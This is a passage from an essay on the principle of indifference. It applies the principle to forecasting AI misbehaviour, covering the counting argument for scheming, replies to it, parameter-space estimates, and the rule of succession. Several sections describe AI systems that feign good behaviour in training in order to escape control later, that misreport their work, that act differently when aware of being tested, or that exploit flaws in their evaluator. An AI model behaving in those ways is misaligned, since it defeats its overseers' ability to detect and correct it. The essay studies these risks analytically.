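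Smithson replies that no sensible sceptic would accept those two options. Sceptics agree that the past has been regular, and ask why the regularities should continue. They would add a third hypothesis, that the chance has been stable until now but will be zero from now on. This fits the past observations exactly as well as the hypothesis that the chance is permanently stable, so no number of yeses can favour one over the other. If the two start with equal probability, the probability of another yes approaches 1/2 as the yeses accumulate.

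Smithson then asks whether his constraint from the card example could exclude the sceptic's partition. The most specific possibilities would be all the ways the chance could vary over time. For any given past, as many continuations put the next chance above 1/2 as don't, on any natural measure. If all the possibilities get equal probability, the next probability assigned is 1/2, whatever has happened so far.

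A chance that never changes may seem a different sort of hypothesis from one that happens to drop to zero this afternoon. Smithson accepts that people can reject his constraint for this reason, but says they must then explain why their own partition is better. I expect most of them would appeal to simplicity, and they may be right to. But simplicity is a reason to give stable chances more weight than their number alone justifies, and the principle of indifference doesn't provide that reason.

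The same problem arises at the most basic level Huemer considers. He assigns a probability of 1/3 each to the hypotheses that laws are deterministic, that they are probabilistic, and that they are Humean. Smithson points out that one could first divide Humean laws from all others, which gives the Humean view 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Both partitions concern equally basic facts, so Huemer's rule gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

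### Descriptions that make no difference

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that if the statement of a problem doesn't specify a detail, changing that detail shouldn't change the answer. Suppose someone knows only that one of n outcomes will occur. Swapping the labels on any two outcomes gives a problem of the same form, so all the outcomes must have the same probability, 1/n. For Bertrand's chord, Jaynes required that the answer not change if someone turned, moved or resized the circle, and found that only 1/2 met this requirement.

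Norton shows how the method works on a puzzle from Richard von Mises about a glass of water and wine. We know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. Spreading probability evenly over this ratio gives a 1/3 chance that there is more wine than water. But the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2, and spreading probability evenly over that gives 2/3. Swapping the words "water" and "wine" turns each description into the other, so the two ratios must have the same distribution. An even spread doesn't meet this requirement, but a density of 1/(x ln 4), where x is either ratio, does, and it gives 1/2. Many other densities also meet it, and they all give 1/2 for this question, though they can differ on others.

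Jaynes also applied the method to changes of unit. He required an unknown length of time to have the same distribution in minutes as in seconds, which leads to a density proportional to 1/t. This density gives each tenfold range the same probability, like the 50% answer for the coding agent's unknown misbehaviour rate. Norton objects that the two descriptions are not quite equivalent, because two experimenters who know each other's units also know that the one using seconds will get a number 60 times larger. This difference may not matter, but deciding that it doesn't is a judgement about the problem. In the water and wine puzzle, by contrast, neither description has any feature that the other lacks.

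A more serious difficulty is that great ignorance allows too many changes. Suppose we know only that a quantity x is between 0 and 1. We could describe it by 1 − x instead. This is also between 0 and 1, and subtracting it from 1 takes us back to x, so Norton counts the two descriptions as perfectly symmetric. They must then have the same distribution, which means that

P(x < 0.2) = P(1 − x < 0.2) = P(x > 0.8).

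But we could also describe the quantity by y = 1 − √(2x − x²). This too is between 0 and 1, and the same formula takes us back from y to x. When x is 0.4, y is 0.2, and y falls as x rises, so

P(x < 0.2) = P(y < 0.2) = P(x > 0.4).

So x is exactly as likely to exceed 0.4 as to exceed 0.8, which leaves no probability for the values in between. The same argument with starting numbers other than 0.2 leaves none for the rest of the range, but the total probability must be 1.

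Jaynes conceded in 1973 that some problems leave so much unspecified that no distribution can satisfy every requirement. In his later book he said that "complete initial ignorance" is too vague to define a problem, and that one must first specify which changes turn the problem into an equivalent one. Norton calls this circular, because it dismisses cases of great ignorance on the ground that the method can't handle them. That seems a little harsh, since people often know that some changes make no difference, such as where on the page someone has drawn a circle, and few would put the square-root formula on that list. But the list then depends on knowledge of the problem, and one has to choose the list instead of a partition.

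### Complete ignorance

Norton finds it far-fetched that some property of one description could entitle us to be indifferent over that description alone. Even if such a property existed, he adds, the paradoxes would return for anyone who didn't know about it. In the water and wine puzzle, no such property can exist, because any distinctive feature of one ratio is also a feature of the other.

He accepts the principle of indifference and the idea that ignorance should stay the same when the description changes, and thinks both are close to platitudes. In his view, the mistake is to assume that a state of complete ignorance must be a probability distribution.

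His argument uses a code that assigns numbers to messages. In one codebook, 6 means "sea", and in another it means "not sea". Someone who is completely ignorant of the facts and expects to use the first book has some degree of belief that message 6 is true. This person has no reason to change it on learning that the second book is in use. So this person must believe a proposition and its negation to the same degree, unless the proposition is certainly true or certainly false.

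One more assumption makes all of these degrees of belief equal. If A implies B, belief in B must be at least as strong as belief in A. And if A implies B, then not-B implies not-A. Writing b for degree of belief, we get

b(A) ≤ b(B) = b(not-B) ≤ b(not-A) = b(A).

The chain begins and ends with b(A), so all its terms are equal. With a few more steps, Norton extends this to propositions that don't imply one another. Under complete ignorance, every uncertain proposition therefore gets the same degree of belief.

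No probability distribution can express complete ignorance. If "a false claim of completion" had the same probability as "a false claim of completion or an invented tool result", the invented tool result would have probability zero, which an ignorant forecaster has no grounds to assign. Norton accepts that people can properly assign equal probabilities when they know enough to identify the right partition, but then they are not completely ignorant. So if equal probabilities over the agent's five cells are ever right, they express something the forecaster knows about the agent.

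Norton's state of ignorance is equivalent to the version of indifference that Eva rejects, so Eva's objection about million-dollar bets on a narrower and a wider range applies to it too.

Eva also rejects preferred partitions and wants a rule that treats all partitions alike. His rule, for finite sets of outcomes, is that a person without relevant evidence should make no comparison at all between the cells of a partition. A person can still be more confident in the wider range than in the narrow one, because they are not cells of the same partition. Eva proves that if someone has no evidence about any partition, only one ordering satisfies both this rule and a weak condition on negations. In that ordering, a person is at least as confident in q as in p only when p logically implies q. The coding agent's forecaster could then say that misbehaviour is more plausible than a false claim of completion,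 but not whether it is more plausible than an acceptable run.

Eva's forecaster can learn, at least when it has some background knowledge. Suppose an urn contains either only green marbles, or marbles of several colours, a tenth of them green. The forecaster starts with no view about which is more plausible, draws a green marble, and becomes more confident that all of them are green. This works because the forecaster already considered "all green, and the draw is green" more plausible than "mixed, and the draw is green". That comparison comes from knowing how draws from urns work, not from logic alone, and the forecaster would need similar knowledge about the agent.

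### Is the evidence really symmetric?

Roger White defends the principle of indifference without choosing a partition. He argues that the evidence in the paradoxes was never symmetric in all the ways they require. Novack's *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference* presents White's argument using a factory that makes square plates, but it applies equally well to the coding agent. Suppose the evidence supports "acceptable" and "misbehaviour" equally, and "acceptable" and "false claim of completion" equally. If equal support carries over from one pair to the next, the evidence also supports "misbehaviour" and "false claim of completion" equally. But misbehaviour includes false claims and three other faults that nobody has ruled out, so the evidence must support it more. At least one of the first two claims of equal support is therefore false. The principle applies only where the evidence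 is symmetric, so it never required contradictory probabilities.

Novack thinks White gives up too much. By assumption, the forecaster has no information that bears on either comparison, so it is hard to see how the evidence could favour one side, or what the forecaster should do about a reason that nobody knows of. White's argument also doesn't show which symmetry is false, so a forecaster can't use it to choose a partition.

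Novack accepts both symmetries but denies that being balanced carries over from one pair to the next. In an example he takes from Branden Fitelson, a witness sees a getaway car, and the police then show the witness a long row of colour samples, two at a time. Neighbouring samples look identical, so the witness never has more reason to choose one of a pair than the other. Yet the first sample may be clearly closer to the car's colour than the thousandth. Novack recognises that one could treat this as a special case, and that the paradox needs only a weaker assumption, which he calls Heredity. Under Heredity, someone who is balanced between two propositions that can't both be true must believe each of them less than anything broader than the other.

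Novack argues against Heredity by imagining a stranger who is thinking of two propositions, P and Q, and says only that they can't both be true but may both be false. It seems reasonable to be balanced between P and not-P, between Q and not-Q, and between P and Q. But P implies not-Q, so not-Q is broader than P, and Heredity would require one to believe Q less than not-Q, rather than equally. Novack concludes that Heredity is false. Since probabilities always obey Heredity, he also has to give up the view that rational degrees of belief are probabilities.

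I find the example persuasive as a description of someone who knows nothing about P and Q, but it is less helpful to someone who has to publish a percentage. White keeps probabilities but leaves it unclear when the evidence is symmetric. Novack can say that the evidence is symmetric in both comparisons, but he can't turn that into a probability.

### Equal shares as the safest choice

According to *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, Keynes and White require equal credences only for propositions for which the evidence is symmetrical. Richard Pettigrew argues for a stronger principle, that a person without evidence should give equal credence to every possibility they recognise. His reason is that equal credences limit how inaccurate the person could be.

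A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score. For each cell, take the difference between the credence and the truth (1 for the cell that turns out true, 0 for the others), square it, and add up the results. If there are n cells with credences p₁ to pₙ, and cell i turns out true, the score is

1 − 2pᵢ + (p₁² + p₂² + ... + pₙ²).

The score is worst when the cell with the lowest credence turns out true. With equal shares, the score is 1 − 1/n whichever cell is true. Any other set of credences gives some cell less than 1/n and has a larger sum of squares, both of which raise the score if that cell turns out true. Equal shares are therefore the only choice that minimises the worst possible inaccuracy. Williamson (2018) argues similarly from practical consequences, concluding that minimising worst-case expected loss requires following the principle of indifference.

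Some people would question whether the worst case should matter so much. A person who gives 90% to one cell risks a bad score but may also get a very good one, and this isn't obviously irrational. But even if we accept Pettigrew's rule, it doesn't specify which cells to use. With two cells for the coding agent, the safest credence in misbehaviour is 1/2, and with five it is 4/5. Each forecast is the safest one on its own partition but scores badly on the other.

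| Credences | Worst score on two cells | Worst score on five cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 for acceptable, 1/8 for each of the four faults | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| 1/5 for each of the five cells | 1.28 | 0.80 |

The forecaster cannot avoid the choice by scoring every event that can be built from the five cells, including "misbehaviour" as a whole. All five cells still enter the calculation in the same way as one another, so the safest credence in each is still 1/5.

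## Can counting possible goals show how likely a trained AI is to scheme?

An AI system schemes if it behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses a narrower definition, in which the system tries to score well in training in order to gain power for itself or other AIs. Suppose a developer trains the coding agent to finish tasks, but the agent comes to want as much computing power as possible. If it understands that it is in training and that the developer would change it if it behaved badly, it may work diligently until it has a chance to escape human control. Until then, its work might look just like that of an agent that only wanted to finish its tasks.

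Carlsmith had little direct evidence about how often training produces AIs that scheme. One way to estimate the probability without such evidence is to count the goals that training might produce.

### The counting argument

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, makes many small changes, each meant to improve performance on some of the training examples. Carlsmith asks what kinds of system would get high reward, meaning a high score in training. Suppose the reward is for collecting gold coins. A system might score well because it wants gold coins, because it wants gold objects and the only ones in training were coins, or because it wants the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it wants them over the long term and expects collecting coins now to help it get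 them later.

The argument then has four steps:

1. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can get high reward with any of a very wide range of long-term goals, provided that scheming is a good way to achieve them.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers that get high reward than possible non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

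The last step applies the principle of indifference, with each possible goal as a cell. Suppose that 1,000 goals lead to scheming and three others lead to high reward without it. If we give each goal equal probability, the probability of scheming is 99.7%. If we instead give equal probability to schemers and to each of the three kinds of non-schemer in the coin example, it is 25%. With only two cells, "schemes" and "doesn't scheme", it is 50%.

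Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and says he isn't sure how to make sense of its last step. Giving each possible system an equal share of the probability would be right if training were equally likely to produce each one, but training may favour one kind of system over another. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican restaurant anyway. If we don't know what Bob prefers, it is tempting to split the probability closer to evenly between the two cuisines, rather than evenly among all the restaurants.

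Counting possible goals also tends to leave out how selective training is. Most arrangements of car parts are not working cars, but people still build working cars. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. Giving every goal the same probability would then make a non-schemer practically impossible. But if each step of training can halve the range of goals, 100 extra steps would be enough to overcome this imbalance, and he understands that training a very large model may take more than a million steps. He adds in a footnote that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems to be infinite. The argument therefore needs a measure, a rule for giving weight to sets of goals, which is only loosely called "counting".

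He is persuaded instead by a weaker, "hazy" argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think training will avoid it. The number of possible goals doesn't determine a probability in this argument, but it explains why he takes scheming more seriously than, say, the possibility that a system performs well so that the laboratory's staff will get raises. He admits that the argument is unprincipled and worries that it may appeal to him partly because people around him take scheming seriously.

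Carlsmith puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human system that pursues goals, understands its own situation and was trained with standard methods on long, real-world tasks. He describes this as "just pulling a number from my gut", and he bases the estimate on many considerations besides counting.

### Why don't networks just memorise?

Belrose and Pope (2024) respond in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parallel argument for a conclusion we know to be false. A network overfits when it learns its training examples without learning the pattern behind them. A network that gets new examples right must compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitted network can do almost anything on new examples. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce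 networks that overfit.

One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 training problems right. Almost none of these functions get even half of the other problems right. If each function were equally likely, we would expect the network to answer only about 5,000 of the remaining 99,999,008 problems correctly. But real networks trained on this task generalise to new problems.

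Giving every function equal probability makes every answer to a new problem equally likely, whatever the training examples were. For the same reason, the forecaster who gave equal weight to every sequence of runs could learn nothing from a thousand runs in which the AI misbehaved. The false prediction therefore comes from choosing to count functions, and would be the same for any other method of learning.

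Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, so their generalisation can't be explained by an inability to represent such functions. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that show this. Goldstein's team trained "poisoned" networks, with an added reward for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Many had parameters close to those of an ordinarily trained network that got 98.5% of new examples right. Larger networks can represent even more of these bad functions, but wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones.

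Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference and conclude that both counting arguments, including the hazy version, fail because they rely on it. There also seem to be many ways for a network to overfit while scoring well in training, and many researchers once expected this to happen, but experience has proved them wrong. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

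That figure needs more support than the failure of the counting argument, since refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't establish a low one. Belrose and Pope briefly give other reasons. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it detects a subtle sign that it could escape. This seems relevant, but they develop it much less thoroughly than the overfitting case, and 0.1% is a very confident forecast to base on it.

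### Are goals more basic than behaviour?

Huemer's rule, which allows equal probabilities only at the most explanatorily basic level, might seem to save the argument about scheming but not the one about overfitting. If a system's goal causes its behaviour, the rule would let us assign equal probabilities to goals but not to behaviours.

Belrose and Pope reply that counting possible goals treats a goal as a separate part of the system, a "goal slot" whose contents could change while everything else stayed the same. They don't expect training to produce such a part, because a system that could pursue any goal would have to keep a lot of information that is useless for its actual task. In their view, saying that a system has a goal just describes a pattern in its behaviour.

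Belrose and Pope add that even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it in the way people imagine. Suppose a hospital's software generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that another program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They think that, given enough plans to choose from, the software would be more likely to pick one that exploits a flaw in the rating program than one that involves blackmailing the hospital's administrators. For example, the plan might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

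Carlsmith also thinks that a trained system's goals may well be a tangle of habits and impulses. But in his reply to Belrose and Pope, he pointed out that explicit goals explain some human behaviour. People buy tickets to New York because they want to go there, and they can say how the ticket will help. If an AI system plans in the same way, describing its goal as only a pattern in its behaviour seems incomplete.

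Even so, Huemer's rule wouldn't justify giving each possible goal equal probability. A trained system's goal has causes, including the system's starting parameters and the examples it learned from. If we assign probabilities to the more basic facts first, we have to start with these causes rather than the goal.

### What does overfitting tell us about scheming?

Carlsmith accepted in his reply that his reasoning would once have given substantial probability to overfitting. He didn't see this as a fault, because someone who knew nothing about how networks learn could reasonably have expected them to overfit, even if that turned out to be wrong.

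He illustrated this by extending the example of Bob. Bob's city now has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, as well as a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Bob turns out to have spent his free time playing golf, although we might have guessed that he went to the cinema. This tells us little about where he had dinner, and a Chinese restaurant still seems a sensible guess.

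The evidence about overfitting would count against scheming if the same preference in training discouraged both. To show this, someone would have to identify a property that training favours and schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate because it would explain why networks learn general patterns. But schemers have so many possible goals that some may be very simple, and a preference for simplicity could then favour scheming.

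Carlsmith doubts that schemers gain much from having simpler goals. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up at most a millionth of the model, so a simpler goal would save very little capacity. A schemer would also have to work out how good behaviour now serves its goal later and keep checking for chances to escape. Carlsmith guesses that the burden of this extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

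Overfitting also differs from scheming in that developers can detect it by testing a network on addition problems it hasn't seen. An overfitted network gets these wrong, whereas a schemer gets them right to look good. Success on new problems is therefore strong evidence against overfitting, but it doesn't distinguish schemers from honest systems.

A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gave more direct evidence about goals. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this, even though countless strange goals would have fitted the new games equally well. This is a good reason not to expect training to produce an arbitrary goal that fits the examples.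 But Steven Byrnes, another commenter, answered that the system was far too limited to scheme. He argued that for a system that can scheme, almost any goal fits the training examples, because the best way to achieve it is to give the right answers until training ends.

### Counting parameter settings

The argument about scheming counts goals, while the argument about overfitting counts functions, each of which specifies what the network does with every possible input. Other defenders of counting say we should count parameter settings instead. Different settings can produce the same function, and a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted that simpler functions correspond to more settings.

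A toy network with two parameters, a and b, shows why this matters. Each parameter can be −1, 0 or 1. The input x is either 0 or 1, and the network answers yes if ax + b is greater than 0. The nine parameter settings produce only four behaviours.

| Answer when x = 0 | Answer when x = 1 | Number of settings | Equal shares among behaviours | Equal shares among settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5 | 1/4 | 5/9 |
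| Yes | Yes | 2 | 1/4 | 2/9 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 1/4 | 1/9 |

Suppose training shows that the right answer for x = 0 is yes. Two behaviours fit, so weighting the behaviours equally gives a probability of 1/2 that the network also answers yes for x = 1. Three settings fit, and two of them answer yes for x = 1, so weighting the settings equally gives 2/3. The first answer is therefore evidence about the second when we count settings, but not when we count behaviours.

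Byrnes argued that counting settings therefore amounts to favouring simplicity, because more settings produce a simpler system. Suppose a system is specified by ten binary digits. A simple system that needs only three of them leaves seven free, so 128 settings produce it. A system that needs eight leaves two free, so only four settings produce it. An argument based on this kind of counting can predict that networks will generalise, so the comparison with overfitting does not refute it.

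Another advantage of parameters over goals and behaviours is that a program draws their starting values at random before training, usually from a uniform or bell-shaped distribution that the developer has chosen. Every region of parameter space therefore has a probability before anyone sorts the regions into categories. The probability of "schemer" would be the total probability of all the settings that make a system a schemer, and dividing schemers into a thousand kinds wouldn't change it. A different starting distribution would give a different answer, but it would also be a different way of training a network. Anyone with access to the code can look up how the program chooses the parameters, whereas nobody had said how Duncan's coin-launching machine chose its speeds.

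It doesn't follow that schemers have the larger share of parameter settings. Byrnes suspected that they do, because leaving a system's goal to chance is simpler than specifying helpfulness. He conceded that deception takes more computation than honesty, which might count against schemers if training favours fast systems. Nobody has worked out which settings would make a large model a schemer, and even people who favour counting parameters accept that they don't understand the parameter space well enough to do so.

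### Measuring a network's share

Researchers can, however, estimate how much of the starting distribution behaves like a particular trained network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure how far they can move from the network's parameters in random directions before its outputs change by more than a small fixed amount. They combine these distances to estimate the probability that a random draw from the starting distribution would land in the surrounding region.

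The simplest version of this estimate is usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude, because most of the region lies along a few directions in which the network can change a great deal, and random samples tend to miss them. Scherlis and Belrose sample these directions more often and correct for the oversampling. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a probability of about 1 in 10³⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ that randomly drawn parameters would fall in the region. Training could still be likely to produce such a model, since it doesn't draw parameters at random until it finds a good set. It is more useful to compare the sizes of different networks' regions.

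Scherlis and Belrose compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one, trained to do well on the training images and badly on others. The poisoned network ended training with the smaller region of parameter space, as we would expect if networks generalise because the settings that do so take up more of that space. But for much of training it had the larger region. The order reversed after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's results on new images clearly fell behind.

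This supports weighting by parameters over equal shares among behaviours, but it falls far short of giving a probability of scheming. Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true values. They also measure the region around one network at a time, while a forecast would need separate totals for all schemers and for all other systems that get high reward. They hope the method will eventually help detect scheming, but they did not test it on schemers.

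### What parameter counting leaves out

Even exact totals would give only the probability of finding a schemer by drawing parameters at random until a set does well in training. Stochastic gradient descent instead starts from one random set and changes it step by step, and it may reach some regions of parameter space more easily than others of the same size.

In the toy network, the answer for x = 0 doesn't depend on a. Suppose training sets every unneeded parameter to 0, a crude version of a common technique for keeping parameters small. Then a is set to 0, and the network always answers yes for x = 1, although counting settings gave this a probability of only 2/3.

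Experiments can partly show how much this matters for real networks. Scherlis and Belrose report that Chiang and colleagues drew parameters at random until they found sets that fit the training data, a method called "Guess & Check". On very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalised much like networks trained by gradient descent. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts, stopping each when it made no errors on the training examples, and counted how often each function appeared. Scherlis and Belrose cite this work as evidence that gradient descent may come close to sampling at random from the networks that fit the training data.

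They still think this is probably not exactly true of real networks. They prefer a weaker hypothesis, that training reaches separate low-error regions in proportion to the share of the starting distribution around them. They also note that some faster training methods often produce networks that generalise worse, so the starting distribution is not the only factor.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the size of the set of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. This measurement would reflect how training searches and would almost exactly equal the probability of the behaviour. Mingard and colleagues approximated such probabilities by training thousands of small networks, but no developer could afford to train a frontier model that many times. Someone would also have to recognise which of the resulting systems were schemers.

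### Testing for scheming directly

Researchers have also tested trained models for behaviour that scheming would produce. In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and found that further training made them much rarer but didn't eliminate them. Such tests measure how often a model misbehaves in particular situations, so they don't require assuming that each possible goal is equally likely. But the models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested, and a schemer would have good reason to do the same. Covert actions don't prove scheming either, because a system that only wants reward may also pretend to be better behaved than it is, as Carlsmith points out.

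## How far do observations remove the effect of the partition?

A forecaster who has observed an AI system can count how often it does each thing instead of assigning every possibility equal probability. For common behaviour, the counts soon make the choice of partition unimportant. But serious faults tend to be rare, so even a long record may contain few or none.

### The rule of succession

Huemer's calculation spread probability evenly over the coding agent's fixed but unknown chance c of misbehaving. After the agent misbehaved in both of two runs, the calculation gave a probability of 3/4 that it would misbehave in the next. A simple picture gives this probability for any record of runs.

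Draw a line from 0 to 1 and drop a marker on it at random. The marker's distance from 0 is c. Each run is then another point dropped at random, and the agent misbehaves if the point lands to the left of the marker, which happens with probability c. After N runs, the marker and the N points divide the line into N + 2 gaps. The next point is equally likely to land in any of these gaps, because points dropped at random are equally likely to fall in any order. If the agent misbehaved in n runs, n points lie to the left of the marker, so there are n + 1 gaps on that side. The probability that it misbehaves next time is therefore

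(n + 1)/(N + 2).

This is the rule of succession, which Laplace introduced in the 18th century.

For a partition with k cells, drop k − 1 markers, which divide the line into k stretches, one for each cell. The markers and points now make N + k gaps. If nᵢ runs fell in cell i, its stretch contains nᵢ + 1 gaps, so the probability that the next run falls in that cell is (nᵢ + 1)/(N + k). Every cell has one gap before the first run, and this gap is its pseudo-count. Forecasters can also start each cell with some other amount a, which gives the general formula

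(nᵢ + a)/(N + ka).

The formula comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which spreads probability over all the possible sets of rates for the k cells. Laplace chose a = 1, which treats all sets of rates alike. The statistician Harold Jeffreys chose a = 1/2, which gives more weight to rates close to 0 or 1, and Williams and colleagues used this value for their yes-or-no questions. Jeffreys wanted a rule that would give the same forecast whether someone described the agent by its rate of misbehaviour or by, say, the square of that rate. His rule prevents conflicts like the one over the cube factory, but only after someone has fixed the cells.

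### A clean record

Suppose the agent completes 100 runs and never misbehaves. Laplace's choice then gives misbehaviour a probability of 1/102 with two cells, and 4/105 with five cells, four of which are faults.

| Record | Pseudo-count per cell | Misbehaviour, two cells | Misbehaviour, five cells | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs, none misbehaving | 1 | 0.98% | 3.81% | 3.9 |
| 100 runs, none misbehaving | 1/2 | 0.50% | 1.95% | 3.9 |
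| 10,000 runs, none misbehaving | 1 | 0.010% | 0.040% | 4.0 |
| 10,000 runs, 100 misbehaving | 1 | 1.01% | 1.04% | 1.03 |

The gap between the two forecasts falls from nearly 3 percentage points after 100 clean runs to 0.03 after 10,000, but the ratio between them rises slightly towards 4, the number of faults on the longer list. With 20 faults, it would approach 20. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on how people will use the forecast. Someone deciding whether to try the agent on one task can ignore 0.03 percentage points. A developer expecting a million runs would prepare for about 100 misbehaving runs under one forecast and about 400 under the other.

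Only observed misbehaviour lowers the ratio. After m misbehaving runs in a long record, the ratio is roughly (m + 4)/(m + 1), which is 2.5 after one, 1.3 after ten and 1.03 after a hundred. The partition therefore has its greatest effect on behaviour that nobody has seen yet. If a fault is dangerous, developers would much rather not let it occur a hundred times to make that effect small.

How someone divides the acceptable runs matters much less. Before any observations, splitting "acceptable" in two lowered the probability of misbehaviour from 80% to 67%. After 100 clean runs, the same split lowers it only from 3.81% to 3.77%. The forecaster would have to divide acceptable runs into 304 kinds to lower the five-cell probability to the two-cell one.

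The higher figure is sometimes justified, because a person who knows four ways for the agent to fail may know more than someone who knows only that it can fail. An engineer who finds four separate weaknesses in a bridge has good reason to worry more. But a forecaster can also lengthen the list without learning anything about the agent, for example by separating false claims about tests from false claims about files, and the formula still raises the probability.

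The forecaster can instead split a single pseudo-count equally among all k cells, so that a = 1/k. After 100 clean runs, the probability of misbehaviour is then 0.50% with two cells and 0.79% with five. However many faults the forecaster lists, it can't exceed 1/101, or 0.99%. The choice of partition can therefore change the forecast by at most a factor of two. It still has some effect because listing more faults gives misbehaviour a larger share of the pseudo-count.

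### A range instead of a number

In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, Walley considers how to predict the colour of the next marble drawn from a bag whose contents are unknown. Because we may not know which colours are possible, he proposes that conclusions should not depend on the set of outcomes we use to describe the draws. The rule of succession violates this principle. If the first six marbles are three blue, two green and one red, the rule gives red a probability of 1/4 on the next draw when the outcomes are "red" and "not red", but 1/5 when they are "red", "blue", "green" and "other".

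Walley's method, the imprecise Dirichlet model, fixes the total number of pseudo-counts, s, and considers every way of dividing them among the cells. The probability of cell i is lowest when it gets none of them and highest when it gets them all:

lower bound = nᵢ/(N + s), upper bound = (nᵢ + s)/(N + s).

With s = 1, red gets a range from 1/7 to 2/7 under either description of the marbles, because the formula doesn't include the number of cells, k. The same bounds apply to an event made of several cells, with nᵢ as their combined count, because those cells together can also receive anything from none to all of s. After 100 clean runs, the coding agent's probability of misbehaviour is between 0 and 0.99%, whether the forecaster lists one fault or a thousand. After 10,000 clean runs, it is between 0 and 0.01%.

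This method has considerable drawbacks. A developer may have promised to release the agent only if the probability of misbehaviour is at most 0.5%. After 100 clean runs, the range still includes probabilities above and below that limit, so it doesn't settle whether to release the agent. The lower bound also stays at zero until someone observes misbehaviour, even if there are strong reasons to expect it. Every unseen fault gets the same range, so the method can't rank a false claim of completion as more likely than an improbable fault such as replying only in Latin. Before the first run, every uncertain event gets the range from 0 to 1.

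The forecaster also has to choose s. According to *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021), Walley suggested 1 or 2, regardless of the data. The developer in the example would need 199 clean runs to bring the upper bound down to 0.5% with s = 1, and 398 with s = 2. Choosing s is still better than choosing k, because people can debate s once and use the same value for every forecast, whereas k changes whenever someone rewrites the list of outcomes.

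Coolen and Augustin, in *Learning from multinomial data*, also give lower and upper probabilities, and they make no assumption about the number of categories. *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) presents a model that meets Walley's requirements and likewise starts without favouring any outcome. Vagueness of this kind may be unavoidable. *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* proves that if a method of inference ignores irrelevant information and never depends on how the problem is represented, it can conclude little more than what follows logically from its premises. As a compromise, the paper suggests requiring the same answer only under some changes of representation, which someone must choose.

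### The catch-all

In the philosophy of science, Abner Shimony used the term "catch-all" for the hypothesis that none of the theories proposed so far is true. A catch-all hypothesis is harder to handle than a catch-all cell such as "other misbehaviour".

Suppose the agent sometimes stalls halfway through a task. A developer gives 60% to a slow tool, 30% to a loop in the agent's plan, and 10% to a catch-all for explanations nobody has thought of. The developer then finds a strange error message in the log, which would appear 10% of the time with a slow tool and 20% of the time with a loop. The two named explanations are now equally probable. But to update the catch-all, the developer needs to know how often the message would appear if the explanation were something unknown. The catch-all's new probability could be anywhere from zero, if the message would never appear, to 45%, if it always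 would. Nobody can work out how often an unspecified explanation would produce the message, so the evidence settles the relative probabilities of the named explanations but not their total.

A catch-all cell doesn't have this difficulty, because graders can count the runs that fall into it. But while it is empty, the pseudo-count formula treats it like any other empty cell. With six cells and a = 1, "other misbehaviour" gets a probability of 1/106 after 100 clean runs, the same as "invented tool result", even though it covers every fault not on the list.

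There is some reason to think people make their catch-alls too small. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that past scientists typically failed to think of serious alternatives to their favourite theories, and that present scientists are probably in the same position. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends a limited version of this argument. If one of five people in an isolated house must have committed a murder, clearing four is enough to convict the fifth. Stanford's worry applies where nobody has good grounds for thinking the list of possibilities is complete, and forecasting a new kind of AI system seems closer to this case than to the isolated house. But it is hard to turn the history of science into a probability for the catch-all because, as Magnus points out, it is unclear how to count theories without first deciding where one ends and another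 begins.

### Estimating unseen kinds from the data

Good and Turing found a way to estimate the probability of unseen outcomes without listing them. As *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts, they developed it during the Second World War while trying to break the Enigma cipher. The estimate is

probability that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once)/N.

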